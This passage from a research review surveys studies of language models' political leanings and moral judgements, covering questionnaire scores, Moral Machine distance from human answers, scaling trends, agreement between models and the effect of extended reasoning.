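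In English, steering moved the model's results to the left or right as intended under all 11 wordings. Directions from English texts also worked in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French, but they often made the model's answers worse. When the researchers steered the model to the left in Turkish, the average number of useless answers rose from 0.6 to 32.8 out of 62.

So this model's political position can be adjusted separately from its size and training. But Llama 3.1 8B is also the small model that Mazeika and colleagues retrained, so the same doubt about more capable models applies here.

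### Evidence that size makes little difference

Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, chose their questions more carefully and found almost no effect of model size. They argue that the Political Compass Test is not a scientific instrument because its makers have published little about how they developed it and some of its propositions are loaded. They therefore added questions from the World Values Survey, bringing the total to 89 statements.

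The researchers gave 11 models each statement in its original wording, reworded, and with its political meaning reversed, and combined each version with ten ways of asking. In most cases, the models answered in their own words and a classifier labeled each answer as agreement, disagreement or neutral. To score a model, the researchers took its net agreement with right-wing statements (the share it agreed with minus the share it disagreed with), subtracted its net agreement with left-wing statements, and halved the result. Scores run from −1 on the left to 1 on the right. A model that agrees with everything scores (1 − 1) / 2 = 0, so a habit of agreeing is not mistaken for a political view.

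Instruction-tuned models leaned left on this measure, but larger ones leaned about as far left as smaller ones. This rests on only two comparisons, between Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and between Falcon models with 7 and 40 billion. The Llama comparison is weak evidence because the larger model is less than twice the size of the smaller, and it is consistent with Exler and colleagues' finding that Llama models with 70 billion parameters are further left than small ones. The Falcon comparison is harder to reconcile with a general leftward trend with size, because the larger model is nearly six times the size of the smaller. Among OpenAI's models, the more capable GPT-4 was close to the centre, while GPT-3.5 was well to the left.

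In the same study, how the models ranked from left to right depended partly on which questions they were asked. The researchers ranked the 11 models once by the Political Compass Test and once by the World Values Survey, then compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one reverses the other. Kendall's τ was 0.71 for economic views and 0.6 for cultural ones. Eleven models make 55 pairs, so about 8 pairs were in opposite orders in the two economic rankings and 11 in the two cultural ones.

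For example, GPT-3.5 agreed with the Political Compass Test proposition that people who can work but refuse to should not expect society's support. It also agreed with the World Values Survey statement that the government should take more responsibility for providing for everyone. Both statements are about state support, but agreeing with the first counts as right-wing and agreeing with the second counts as left-wing.

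Larger models are not consistently fairer in how they handle other people's politics either. In *When Bigger Isn't Better*, Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026) had 13 models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families summarise sets of news articles from left-wing, centrist and right-wing publishers. They scored the summaries on five measures of fairness, including how evenly a summary represented the three sides and whether it kept the articles' sentiment towards the people they mentioned. Size had the largest effect on the scores, but the effect varied by family, and mid-sized models often did best. For example, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model did better overall than the 27-billion-parameter one.

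These scores do not directly measure a model's own position, since a model could lean left on a questionnaire and still summarise a conservative article fairly. But the scores make it risky to assume that any trend in questionnaire answers as models grow will carry over to the work people give them.

### Comparing 43 models with legislators, judges and voters

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) applied methods that political scientists had developed for people. It asked 43 models to vote on 1,221 bills as members of the US House of Representatives, decide 1,749 cases as Supreme Court justices, and answer 46 policy questions as voters. This placed the models on the same scales as 1,327 members of Congress, 16 justices and 60,000 survey respondents. The scales are based on patterns of agreement. For example, legislators who often vote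 together are placed close to each other, and a model is placed close to the legislators whose votes resemble its own.

The models looked more or less liberal depending on whom the researchers compared them with. On the main dimension dividing the parties in Congress, the models were to the left of most Republicans and were spread across nearly the whole gap between the parties. On court cases, they were all to the left of moderate conservatives such as Chief Justice John Roberts. On the voter questions, every model was on the Democratic side, and some were more liberal than the average strong Democrat.

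The models' order from liberal to conservative also changed. GLM 5 Turbo, a Chinese model, was among the most conservative models on bills and court cases but among the most liberal on the voter questions. Microsoft's Phi 3.5 MoE was among the most liberal on bills but among the most conservative on the voter questions. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, was among the most liberal on both bills and court cases.

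Some of these positions are unreliable. When the researchers shuffled the order of the options, Llama 3.2 1B's votes on bills were no more consistent than chance, so its place among the liberals on that test may reflect which option came first. Its answers on court cases were stable. GLM 5 Turbo answered few of the voter questions when the researchers reworded the prompt, so its liberal score depends heavily on one wording.

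The versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters provide better evidence, because Gurgurov and colleagues also tested them. The table shows where these two models, Grok 3 and the median voter fall on the voter questions from 2022. On this scale, 0 is the average strong Democrat and 1 is the average strong Republican.

| Issue | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Grok 3 | Median voter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
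| Health care | −0.21 | −0.21 | −0.21 | 0.39 |
| Gun control | 0.07 | 0.33 | 1.05 | 0.33 |
| Immigration | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Abortion | 0.65 | 0.60 | −0.09 | 0.26 |
| Climate | −0.02 | −0.02 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Police | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| Government spending | −0.24 | −0.24 | −0.24 | 0.25 |
| Executive orders | −0.15 | −0.15 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Simple average | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.30 |

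The two Llamas hardly differed, except on gun control, where the larger one was further right. On the 2024 questions, the larger model was to the right of the smaller one on four of nine issues and to the left only on taxes. But on the Political Compass Test, the larger model was much further to the libertarian left.

Aldahoul and colleagues report in a supplementary note that the smaller Llama 3.1 leaned Democratic on bills and the larger one leaned Republican. This is weaker evidence because the note also lists Llama 3.2 among the most Republican-leaning models, while the main text puts its 1-billion-parameter version among the most liberal. But the results on court cases also suggest that larger models can be more conservative. The four most liberal models on those cases were all small, and the models nearest the centre included Nemotron 3 120B and Qwen 3.5 35B.

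### Is there one direction of scale?

*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) justifies using the Political Compass Test by citing earlier work in which models' political leanings pointed the same way across many questionnaires. Most of the results above are compatible with models leaning left on almost every test. But finding out whether larger models are further left than smaller ones requires ranking them, and two tests that place every model left of centre can still rank them differently.

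Whether larger models are further left depends on the test. They were further left in the three families that took the Political Compass Test and among the Llamas that took the Wahl-O-Mat, but not for the two Llama 3.1 models on American voter questions or for Falcon in the study by Faulborn and colleagues. If greater capability drew models towards one political position, one would expect the same two models to differ in the same direction on any reasonable test of political views.

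Some of these tests measure political views better than others. The text of a bill or a court case often gives little hint of which answer is the liberal one, and Aldahoul and colleagues found that models' votes scattered as a result. On court cases, the typical model sided with each camp about half the time. Answers to the voter questions are easier to interpret, since most people know which side supports a ban on assault rifles. A trend that appeared on the voter questions and the Political Compass Test but not on court cases would be fairly convincing, but for Llama 3.1 the first two tests give conflicting results.

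### Strong views on single issues

The table also shows that models with the same overall score can differ on individual issues. Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 70B both have a simple average of 0.17, but on abortion Grok is to the left of strong Democrats, while Llama is closer to strong Republicans. Grok is slightly to the right of strong Republicans on gun control, and Llama is close to them on immigration. Comparing only the averages would wrongly suggest that the two models had converged.

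Aldahoul and colleagues found that many models mix left-wing and right-wing views. Phi 3.5 MoE scored 1.45 on policing and −0.65 on climate, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 1.05 on gun control and −0.21 on health care. But GPT-4o was at or to the left of the average strong Democrat on every issue. An earlier European study by Tanise Ceron and colleagues, which Gurgurov and colleagues cite, found that models with more than 20 billion parameters were further left overall but combined left-wing views on climate with right-wing views on law and order.

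The researchers attribute the models' apparent moderation to strong views that cancel out. On the voter questions, though, about half of all positions (counting each model on each issue) were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's, and only about 3% were more conservative than the average strong Republican's. Single-issue scores can also rest on very few questions. The immigration score comes from four, so one changed answer can move it a lot.

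The models' answers to the voter questions were also more consistent than most people's. The researchers coded conservative answers as 1 and liberal ones as −1 and calculated the variance, which is 1 for an even mixture and 0 when all answers point the same way. The models averaged 0.60 (equivalent to about 82% of answers on one side), about the same as strong partisans (0.61), while the median voter scored 0.79 (about 73%). The three base models in the study were less consistent and mostly closer to the centre than their instruction-tuned versions, which suggests that post-training accounts for much of the pattern.

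### Does forced choice create the views it measures?

The objection behind the "No preference" experiment with GPT-4o comes from Röttger and colleagues. They found that 10 of the 12 earlier papers on the Political Compass Test had instructed models to pick one of the four options. They argue that if a model would not take a side by default, the side it takes when instructed to choose is weak evidence of its political values.

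Ten models were given the options without being told to choose one. Four of them, including both versions of GPT-4, never gave a valid answer, and even the most compliant model gave one for only about three quarters of the propositions. In a sample of 100 invalid answers, the model stated that it could not express an opinion in 95 and gave arguments for both sides in 63.

The researchers then added that the user would lose their job, or that the user's grandmother would die, if the model didn't choose an answer. GPT-3.5 mostly complied with instructions to choose, but GPT-4 still gave few or no valid answers. Differences in scores between weaker and stronger models may therefore partly reflect how readily they follow such instructions.

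Small changes in wording also affected the results. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion instead of asking how it "perceives" the propositions, its coordinates moved from (−1.5, −1.9) to (−3.2, −4.4). That straight-line distance of about 3 points is greater than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's 2020 chart. But GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, the two models in this experiment, stayed on the libertarian left under every wording. Gurgurov and colleagues describe the models' answers as more right-leaning and libertarian when they could write freely than their earlier answers.

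Later studies have addressed parts of this objection. Gurgurov and colleagues used 11 wordings from Röttger and colleagues and found the trend with size in the average over all of them, so it probably isn't an accident of one phrasing. But they still told the models to pick one option. Faulborn and colleagues dropped that requirement for nine of their ten ways of asking, and instruction-tuned models still leaned left, so forced choice cannot be the only source of the lean. Size made little difference in their study, however. The two studies tested different models, so it is unclear whether the free answers explain why the trend was missing.

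Aldahoul and colleagues reworded their voter questions and measured how well each model's new answers matched its old ones, using a statistic that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Among the 33 models that kept answering, agreement averaged about 0.77 for small changes of wording and 0.62 when the prompt asked for the model's answer "as an LLM". The other ten stopped giving usable answers to many questions under at least one wording. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the more capable models in the study, gave no usable answers to the reworded voter prompts. If strong models stop answering like this, a chart of politics against capability will describe only the models that still answer.

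The same researchers also tested models without a questionnaire. They took 1,019 political conversations that Americans had had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, put the users' questions to five newer models, and had three other models judge whether each reply was liberal, conservative or neutral. Depending on the model, 64% to 81% of replies were judged neutral, and liberal replies outnumbered conservative ones for every model. The judges agreed only moderately with each other and, as language models, may share the lean they were judging.

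In the original conversations, GPT-4 was more balanced than the less capable GPT-3.5. Liberal replies exceeded conservative ones by 2.1 percentage points for GPT-4 and by 8.6 points for GPT-3.5. Faulborn and colleagues found the same order with survey questions. The two models also differ in training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of capability, but it counts against the idea that more capable models must be further left.

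## Moral judgement tests and the distance from human answers

Moral tests cover questions that political questionnaires mostly leave out, such as whether it is wrong to mock your own employer or whom a car should spare if its brakes fail. Many of these tests come with answers from large samples of people, so researchers can measure how far a model's answers are from the human average. Two such studies seem to contradict each other, as one found that larger models' answers were further from people's and the other found that they were closer.

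### Moral foundations theory

The first study uses moral foundations theory, which the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed in 2004. The theory makes four claims and would fail if any of them were false. *A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models* (Zangari, Greco and colleagues, 2024) lists them: some moral foundations are innate, culture shapes them, people usually make moral judgements quickly and automatically, and there are several foundations, which can conflict.

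The original theory had five foundations, and Haidt later added liberty. The examples in the table come from short scenarios that the political scientist Scott Clifford and colleagues wrote in 2015. Kirgis (2025) gave these scenarios to language models in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*.

| Foundation | What it concerns | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Suffering and vulnerability | A teenager laughs at an amputee |
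| Fairness | Cheating and cooperation | A student copies a classmate's exam answers |
| Loyalty | Standing by one's group | An employee jokes with competitors about the company's bad year |
| Authority | Respect for rank and tradition | A girl takes the car against her father's orders |
| Sanctity | Purity and disgust | A man has sex with a frozen chicken, then cooks it |
| Liberty | Resistance to domination | A man tells his fiancée to join his political party |

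Haidt and others found that American liberals put the most weight on care and fairness, while conservatives weighted the five original moral foundations about equally. They call care and fairness the individualizing foundations, and loyalty, authority and sanctity the binding ones. *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) reports a similar grouping among 1,282 Norwegians. Scores for care and fairness correlated at 0.61, and scores for the binding foundations correlated with each other at 0.64 to 0.67. Correlations between individualizing and binding foundations were lower, at 0.08 to 0.37.

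Language models have also learned the link between moral foundations and politics. In *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates*, Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2026) told 12 models either to endorse or to reject a moral foundation and then gave them the Political Compass Test. On average, endorsing care instead of rejecting it moved a model 5.8 points to the economic left and 3.7 points towards the libertarian end. Endorsing authority moved it 2.9 points to the right and 6.8 points towards the authoritarian end. So if larger models give more weight to harm and less to obedience, political tests should place them further towards the libertarian left.

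However, psychologists disagree about how well the theory describes people. *Remapping the foundations of morality* cites critics who question why these five foundations should count as fundamental, and a meta-analysis in which the foundations had almost no correlation with political orientation in Black samples. The standard questionnaire also has problems. In *Moral Foundations Questionnaire and Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale*, a study of Dutch translations, Cronbach's alpha was below 0.53 for every foundation on the short version, so answers to questions about the same foundation did not agree well. According to *A quantitative survey measure of moral evaluations of patient substance misuse*, Iurino and Saucier found that the questionnaire did not work well across 27 countries. Zangari and colleagues describe more favourable studies, including one in Sweden where five foundations fitted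 the answers better than two or three, though still imperfectly.

### Larger models further from Americans

Kirgis gave 116 of these scenarios to 21 models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The models rated how wrong each behaviour was, from 0 ("not at all wrong") to 4 ("extremely wrong"). For most models, the score for a scenario is the average of ten answers. The human baseline is the average rating from a nationally representative sample of Americans.

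The models and the Americans ranked the kinds of violation in roughly the same order, but on average the models judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity less harshly. The gap was widest for loyalty, especially among OpenAI's models.

Kirgis then used principal component analysis to plot the models and the human average in two dimensions. For almost every developer, larger and more capable models were further from the human average than smaller and earlier ones. They moved towards care, fairness and liberty and away from loyalty and authority, a shift towards the liberal pattern.

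Kirgis calls the results preliminary. The trend comes from a plot of 21 models, without a statistical test, and newer models tend to be larger. The cause is also unclear. Developers train models to be honest, and honesty often conflicts with loyalty, as when an employee has to decide whether to admit that the company did badly. Kirgis suggests that this training could explain the low loyalty scores without any general change in moral outlook.

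The plot also gives little support to the idea that capable models converge on one profile. OpenAI's models after GPT-3.5 clustered together, away from other developers' models.

A score for care may also mean something different for a model than for a person. Across the models, care correlated strongly with sanctity and authority, rather than with fairness as the theory predicts. Kirgis suspects that this is because all developers try to prevent toxic output. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that models' internal representations did not reproduce the split between individualizing and binding foundations.

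### Early models that looked conservative

An earlier study, *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues, 2023), found the opposite political pattern. The researchers gave the standard questionnaire to four versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 and to Google's PaLM, asking each question 50 times and keeping the most common answer. They then compared each model with liberals, moderates and conservatives in three human samples (anonymous internet users, American students and Korean students) by adding up the differences on the five original foundations.

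Four of the five models were closest to a group of conservatives. DaVinci2, a large version of GPT-3, was at a distance of 1.23 from the conservative internet users and 4.03 from the liberal ones. DaVinci3, which OpenAI probably trained with human feedback, was closest to moderate Koreans.

Random answers could make a model look conservative on this test. Conservatives weight the five foundations about equally, and a model that picked its ratings at random would do the same on average. Since randomness shrinks the measured differences between foundations, a model that favours care and fairness could seem to grow more liberal just by answering less randomly. But randomness cannot fully explain DaVinci2's answers, because the model put fairness and care highest and authority lowest.

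Abdulhai and colleagues also noticed that DaVinci2 was closer to people than the smaller versions of GPT-3, and concluded that feedback training had then moved DaVinci3 further away. Whether it did depends on which people the models are compared with. By their figures, DaVinci3 was further than DaVinci2 from three of the nine human groups, including the conservative internet users, but closer to five, including all three Korean groups.

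### Crash dilemmas and the scaling result

The study that found larger models gave more human-like answers used the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories about whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should kill. The scenarios vary nine factors: species (human or pet), the number of characters, age, gender, fitness, social status, whether pedestrians are crossing legally, whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the car has to swerve.

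Each factor gets a preference weight, which is the average change in a character's probability of being spared when only that factor changes. If characters survive 80% of the time when they are human and 20% when they are pets, the weight for species is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A weight of 0 means the factor makes no difference. Takemoto (2024), in *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, adapted the test by having a program write the scenarios and asking models to answer "Case 1" or "Case 2".

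Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, used this method on 75 model configurations, which had between 0.27 billion and 1,000 billion parameters. Some were the same model with and without extended reasoning. The distance D between a model's nine weights m and the human weights h is:

D = √( (m₁ − h₁)² + (m₂ − h₂)² + … + (m₉ − h₉)² )

Larger models gave answers closer to human answers. The best-fitting curve was D ∝ S^−0.10, where D is the distance from human answers and S is the number of parameters. On this curve, a model with ten times as many parameters has a distance about 21% smaller, because 10^−0.10 is about 0.79. Halving the distance would take about 1,000 times as many parameters, because 1,000^−0.10 is about 0.50.

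The R² was 0.50, so model size accounts for half of the variation in the logarithm of distance. An equation in which distance falls linearly with the logarithm of size fitted almost as well, with an R² of 0.47, so the data do not establish the exact form of the relationship. The sizes of the GPT and Claude models are estimates because their developers do not publish them.

Takemoto then allowed for differences between model families, release date and whether a model used extended reasoning. Release date made no detectable difference, although 95% of the models came out in 2024 and 2025, which leaves little time for a trend to show. Leaving out the terms for family and date, the fitted equation is:

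log₁₀ D = constant − 0.120 log₁₀ S − 0.156 R + 0.057 R log₁₀ S

S is now in billions of parameters, and R is 1 for models with extended reasoning and 0 for the rest. For a model with 1 billion parameters, log₁₀ S is 0, so extended reasoning multiplies the distance by 10^−0.156, or 0.70, which is a 30% reduction. At 100 billion parameters, the reasoning terms sum to −0.156 + 2 × 0.057 = −0.042, which is a reduction of only 9%. The estimated reduction reaches zero at around 550 billion parameters, though the interaction term is too uncertain to fix that point precisely.

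A benefit mostly limited to small models suggests that longer reasoning helps them read the scenario correctly and answer less randomly. If it led models to moral views they could not otherwise reach, we might expect the strongest reasoners to benefit too. But models with extended reasoning often differ in training as well, so switching extended reasoning on and off in a single model is a better test.

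### How close is close?

A model that chose by coin flip would be at a distance of about 1.2 from people, which is a useful baseline for other models. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2025), which tested 52 models, gives human weights of roughly 0.7 for number of characters, 0.6 for species, 0.5 for age, 0.4 for legality, 0.3 for status, 0.2 for fitness, and 0.1 each for gender and for passengers against pedestrians. A coin-flipper has a weight of 0 for everything, so its distance from people is the square root of the sum of the squares of these weights, or slightly more if people also have a preference about swerving.

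Llama models with 70 billion parameters had a distance of 0.7 to 0.8 from human answers, which is closer than random answers would be but still far. Claude 3 Opus had a distance of 1.2. It had strong preferences rather than answering at random, but some of them were the reverse of people's. For example, it tended to spare people who were less fit or of lower status.

The worst small models were further from human answers than random answers would be, at distances of up to 2.0. A habit of choosing the same option can explain this. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that Takemoto's program did not distribute the factors evenly between the two options. "Case 1" spared the larger group about 75% of the time when the groups differed in size, and "Case 1" usually spared the pets when people were set against pets. A model that always answered "Case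 1" would seem to care about saving more lives and to prefer pets to humans.

A model that always answered "Case 2" would seem to prefer humans and smaller groups. The Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, whose answers were furthest from people's, had this odd combination, with weights of about 0.6 for species and −0.4 for number of characters. Their distance from human answers may therefore reflect the order of the options more than moral views.

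After balancing the options, Oh and Demberg asked four models the same questions in 16 formats with the same meaning. Llama 2 7B gave the same answer in all 16 formats in none of the scenarios, Llama 3 8B in 1.3% of them, and Llama 3.1 70B in 12.6%. Takemoto's 2026 study took its scenario method from the 2024 study, so some of the trend with size may arise because larger models are less prone to favouring one option. Larger models would then look more human partly because their answers depend more on the content of the question.

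### How both results can hold

The crash dilemmas don't test judgements of disloyalty or disobedience. People give the most weight to saving more lives and to saving humans over pets, and a model can learn to share these preferences while judging disloyalty more and more leniently. The human samples also differ, since Kirgis used Americans and Takemoto used volunteers from around the world. Takemoto measured distance across all nine weights, but Kirgis judged the trend from a two-dimensional plot, which can hide differences between models.

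The studies also tested different models. Takemoto's smallest had 0.27 billion parameters, while Kirgis mostly tested leading models. Models might first move closer to people as they learn to understand the questions, then move away as they develop strong preferences of their own. OpenAI's models fit this pattern. In bin Ahmad and Takemoto's results, the distance from human answers was 0.7 to 0.9 for GPT-3.5, 0.6 to 0.8 for GPT-4 and 0.9 to 1.0 for most of the newer GPT-4o family.

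Some of this later distance arises because models are more decisive. Suppose that 80% of people would save a human instead of a pet, which gives a human weight of 0.6. A model that always sides with this majority has a weight of 1, which is 0.4 away from the average. Takemoto's 2024 study had already suggested that models were more uncompromising than people.

Both trends appear in one study, *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues, 2025), which gave 15 models the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale. The scale measures agreement from 1 to 7 with two ideas. Impartial beneficence means helping everyone equally, even when this requires personal sacrifice, and instrumental harm means hurting some people for a greater good. The table compares 282 ordinary people with weaker and stronger models from the same developers.

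| | Impartial beneficence | Instrumental harm |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 → GPT-4 | 4.78 → 3.64 | 3.03 → 2.04 |
| Mistral 7B → Mixtral 8x7B | 5.58 → 4.21 | 3.22 → 2.11 |
| Claude 3 Haiku → Claude 3 Opus | 4.43 → 3.13 | 2.12 → 2.97 |
| Ordinary people | 3.65 | 3.31 |

On impartial beneficence, all three stronger models were closer to human answers than the weaker models were. On instrumental harm, Claude 3 Opus was also closer, but GPT-4 and Mixtral were further away because their answers opposed it more strongly. The combined distance across both scores rises slightly from 1.16 for GPT-3.5 to 1.27 for GPT-4, but falls much more from 1.93 for Mistral 7B to 1.32 for Mixtral. So even on the same questions, whether a stronger model counts as more human can depend on the model family and on how one combines the scores.

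### From closeness to people to closeness between models

Neither Kirgis nor Takemoto directly measured how much models agree with each other. But by the triangle inequality, the distances of two models from the human average, D(A) and D(B), limit the gap between them:

|D(A) − D(B)| ≤ gap ≤ D(A) + D(B)

In Takemoto's simplest fit, a typical model with 1 billion parameters is about 1.4 from human answers, and one with 1,000 billion is about 0.7. Two models of the same size can be at most twice that distance from each other, so the limit falls from about 2.8 for the small models to 1.4 for the large ones. That is still more than the distance between human answers and random answers.

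The actual gap between two models depends on the directions in which they differ from people. If those differences are unrelated (at right angles, in geometric terms), the two large models are √2 × 0.7, or about 1.0, apart, compared with 2.0 for the small ones, which would be real convergence. But if small models share a bias towards answering "Case 2", they could all be far from people and close to each other, and would then move apart as the bias faded.

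Takemoto does not settle whether larger models converge on one moral profile or each only become more consistent. The earlier results for 52 models show that strong models can differ considerably. GPT-4 preferred to spare pedestrians over passengers (a weight of about 0.5), while Claude 3 Opus preferred to spare passengers (−0.4).

Kirgis finds that more capable models give answers further from those of Americans. This is compatible with either convergence or divergence, because models whose answers are further from people's can also be further from each other, but they don't have to be.

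The human average may not represent anyone. Suppose half of humanity gives age a weight of 0.8 and the other half gives it 0.2. A model that matches the average of 0.5 matches neither half, while a model with a weight of 0.8 matches half of humanity but scores as 0.3 away from the average. The countries in the Moral Machine study do fall into distinct groups, which *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (2024) lists as Western, Eastern and Southern. Most of the participants came from Western countries.

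Some averages vary less from place to place. Marraffini and colleagues mention a survey of 15,420 people in ten Latin American countries with averages of 3.88 for impartial beneficence and 3.38 for instrumental harm, close to those from their much smaller sample. But *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024) compared 19 models with Moral Machine participants across more than 100 languages and found that most of the models were not strongly aligned with people's preferences. In *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025), the mid-sized Gemma 9B matched the moral views of many countries well, while some large Llama models had near-zero or negative correlations.

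### Do models agree with each other on moral dilemmas?

In *From Stability to Inconsistency*, Jotautaitė, Phuong and colleagues (2025) gave GPT, Claude, Llama and Gemini models 1,079 dilemmas, each with six possible actions, one for each moral foundation. Every model chose care and fairness most often and rarely chose sanctity or loyalty. The researchers attribute this to training data from Western industrialised countries.

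Part of the agreement may come from the questions. GPT-4o wrote the dilemmas, and the researchers found it hard to make all six actions equally appealing. Care was well represented in 1,068 dilemmas but sanctity in only 803. The answers also changed with the format. GPT-4o accepted the sanctity option comparatively often when it judged one action at a time instead of choosing among several.

Agreement is also easier to find on familiar or uncontroversial cases. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) found broadly similar reasoning across models but warns that famous dilemmas may prompt well-rehearsed summaries. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), five leading models gave the same verdict on 79 of 100 scenarios and disagreed mostly on scenarios that philosophers also dispute.

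Models agreed less about everyday conflicts. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) asked GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B who was to blame in 2,939 disputes from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?". Qwen's agreement with the other three was only 0.32 to 0.44 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Random variation in Qwen's answers does not easily explain this, because DeepSeek's answers varied more from run to run.

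When the researchers changed the order of verdict and explanation or moved the instructions, the models kept the same verdict only 67.6% of the time (a kappa of 0.55). This self-agreement was only somewhat higher than Qwen's agreement with other developers' models.

The best evidence that stronger models agree more with each other comes from Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*. They gave 500 short moral questions to people, to three leading models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2), and to four smaller open models with 12 or 27 billion parameters. Pairs of leading models gave the same verdict 91.2% of the time on average, compared with 88.1% for pairs of people.

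For three of the five kinds of question, the researchers also compared the reasons people and models gave. In everyday cases, respondents could say an act was wrong because it caused harm, broke a promise or violated one of eight other principles. The table shows how closely the reasons matched, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Reasons compared | Two people | Two leading models | Two open models | A person and a model |
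|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principles in everyday cases | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.35 |
| Principles in cases about duties | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Why an excuse fails or succeeds | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Why a treatment is just or unjust | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.65 |

The leading models agreed on reasons more than the open models did in all four rows, as one would expect if models converge as they improve. The gap is notable because one might expect the open models to agree unusually well, since two are Google's Gemma models and the other two are Slovenian models built on the Gemma family. Yet the leading models' shared reasons were not especially close to human ones, since people and models matched less well than two people did in every row.

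Some of the difference could still be noise, because the study does not correct for how consistently each model answers. Size alone did not reliably bring the open models' answers closer to people's. The larger Gemma matched the majority human verdict more often than the smaller one (85.9% against 78.5%), but the two Slovenian models both matched it 80% of the time. The larger Slovenian model did better than the smaller one on everyday morality and on weighing up people's welfare, but worse on duties and justice.

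## The same model with and without extended reasoning

The leading models that agreed closely in the study by Machidon and colleagues differ from the open ones in size, training data, post-training and developer, so the study can't show whether better reasoning explains their agreement. Switching extended reasoning on and off in one model is a cleaner test because the parameters stay the same. If the model's answers change by more than chance would explain, the reasoning is the likely cause. Takemoto's estimate that extended reasoning brings small models closer to people lacks this control because it rests partly on comparisons between different models.

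Comparing a model's answers with and without extended reasoning doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because developers also train models how to reason. They often reward reasoning that ends in the right answer to a mathematical or programming problem, and post-training can also shape how a model reasons about sensitive subjects. A model may therefore have learned which moral conclusions its reasoning should reach. It may also have learned to give those conclusions without writing out the steps, in which case its answers would be the same in both modes even though reasoning had once shaped them.

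### The argument that better reasoning leads to agreement

The argument has four premises:

1. Some moral and political answers have better support than others, and any good enough reasoner can find that support.
2. A model that reasons for longer makes fewer mistakes about such questions.
3. The reasoning settles the answer, instead of defending one that the model would have given anyway.
4. Reasoners who start from different values still arrive at the same answers.

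If all four claims are true, models should agree more with extended reasoning on than with it off. Experiments on models can't directly test the claim that some moral answers have better support, which is close to moral realism, the view that there are moral facts. They can at least partly test the other three. But more agreement would not prove the argument right, since models with similar training might agree for that reason alone.

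### Does thinking bring models closer together?

*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* tests the effect of extended reasoning most directly. It gave 100 moral scenarios to Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.1 and Qwen3.5 397B. Each model judged every scenario three times with thinking off and three times with a light thinking setting, and the majority verdict in each setting counted.

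Turning thinking on changed the verdict in 1% of scenarios for Claude and Gemini, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek and 9% for Qwen. Agreement among the five models, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.78 with thinking off and 0.79 with it on.

Thinking seemed to increase agreement more on the 21 scenarios where the models had disagreed. On these, an average of 5.4 of the ten possible pairs of models agreed with thinking off, and 6.7 with it on. But on the 79 scenarios where all five models had agreed, turning thinking on led one model to dissent in four cases.

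Some of this would probably have happened even if thinking had no effect. The 21 scenarios are the ones on which the models happened to disagree in the first run, and verdicts sometimes vary by chance. A second run with thinking still off would probably have shown more agreement on those 21 and less on the other 79. Counting all 100 scenarios together avoids the problem:

- thinking off: (79 × 10 + 21 × 5.4) / 1,000 = 90.3% of pairs agree
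- thinking on: (75 × 10 + 4 × 6 + 21 × 6.7) / 1,000 = 91.5% of pairs agree

So the models came closer by about one percentage point. They may have had little chance to move further, because some of the thinking was very short. Claude averaged 33 tokens (words or pieces of words), or a sentence or two, while Qwen averaged 2,639. Gemini's thinking can't be switched off completely, so its two settings were "minimal" and "low".

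Extended reasoning can also bring models' answers closer to people's on one question and move them further away on another. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) tested seven models with and without extended reasoning. The models read about two patients who need the same kidney, only one of whom, Patient B, has a history of behaviour such as heavy drinking or smoking. Five of the seven held Patient B more responsible with reasoning than without it, which brought them closer to people's ratings.

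However, the models did not act on those ratings. Among people, 67.6% gave the kidney to Patient A. Most models chose to decide at random both with and without extended reasoning, and reasoning if anything made this more common. On this question the models mostly agree with each other and disagree with the public, although Llama 4 Scout gave the kidney to Patient A almost every time.

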